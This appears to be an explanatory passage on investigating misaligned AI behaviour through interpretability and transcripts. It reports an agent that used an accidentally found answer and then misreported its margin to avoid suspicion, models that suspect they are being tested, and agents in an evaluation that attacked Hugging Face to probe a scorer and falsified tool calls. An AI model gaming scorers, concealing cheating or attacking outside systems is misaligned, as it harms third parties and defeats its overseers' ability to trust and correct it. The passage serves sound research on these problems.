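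The same card compares the pretrained model with the final one. The researchers took transcripts that had ended in various kinds of misaligned action, cut them just before the action, and had both models continue them. Cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. Sharing a transcript keeps the two runs from diverging before the action. But the final model wrote the transcript, so the earlier steps may already lead towards the action, and the comparison misses any effect of training on those steps.

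Anthropic then tried to explain these changes using the model's features, and largely failed. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a change in how active the feature was did little to identify the cause. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, because it found examples that had directly rewarded similar behaviour.

Other evidence in the card is correlational. In one transcript from an earlier version of the model, an overly broad database search revealed the answer to the task. The agent used the answer, then reported a wider margin of error to avoid suspicion. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion followed as it chose the margin. This sequence supports the view that the agent found the answer by accident but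 concealed this deliberately. It doesn't show that those features caused the concealment, because the researchers didn't change them and run the agent again.

The card also reports how often the model seems to suspect a test. In automated audits, 7.6% of turns showed signs of this, judging by the model's own words and a tool that describes its activations in plain language. In most of those turns, the model hadn't mentioned the suspicion. The figure was roughly 0.3% in about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal use of the coding agent. The rate was particularly high in some scenarios, including those about self-preservation under threat of shutdown. An edit that adds or removes such a threat could therefore also change whether the model suspects a test.

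Steering can help check whether the model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested in an earlier version of the model and repeated its audits. Cooperation with harmful instructions rose modestly, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some reassurance that the model wouldn't show much more of those behaviours without that suspicion. But the steering vectors came from contrasting sets of prompts, and results from a probe built in a similar way matched the plain-language descriptions only weakly, so the steering may have suppressed only part of the model's representation of being tested.

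### A real incident, investigated through text

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found over six days at OpenAI. Their two main sources of data were text rather than activations: about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

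Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read them. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the incident. In over 7% of the transcripts, the agents being investigated had deliberately falsified tool calls, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

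METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. It also concluded that the agents looked for ways to cheat because they had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR located the first cause in the agents' written reasoning and messages and the second in their tasks. Both are plausible readings of a large record, but testing them directly would require changing something and running the agents again. For example, a researcher could restart agents from the point where they found the shared message board, give half of them solvable tasks, and count how many joined the attack.

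Even that test would cover only part of the incident, because about 1,200 agents were influencing one another, and changing one agent's activations would leave the requests from all the others in place. According to The Decoder, METR says that thorough investigations would need complete transcripts, classifiers run over the training data, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It would also help to look for the cause in how the model learned to act, by removing parts of the training data and measuring how the behaviour changes.
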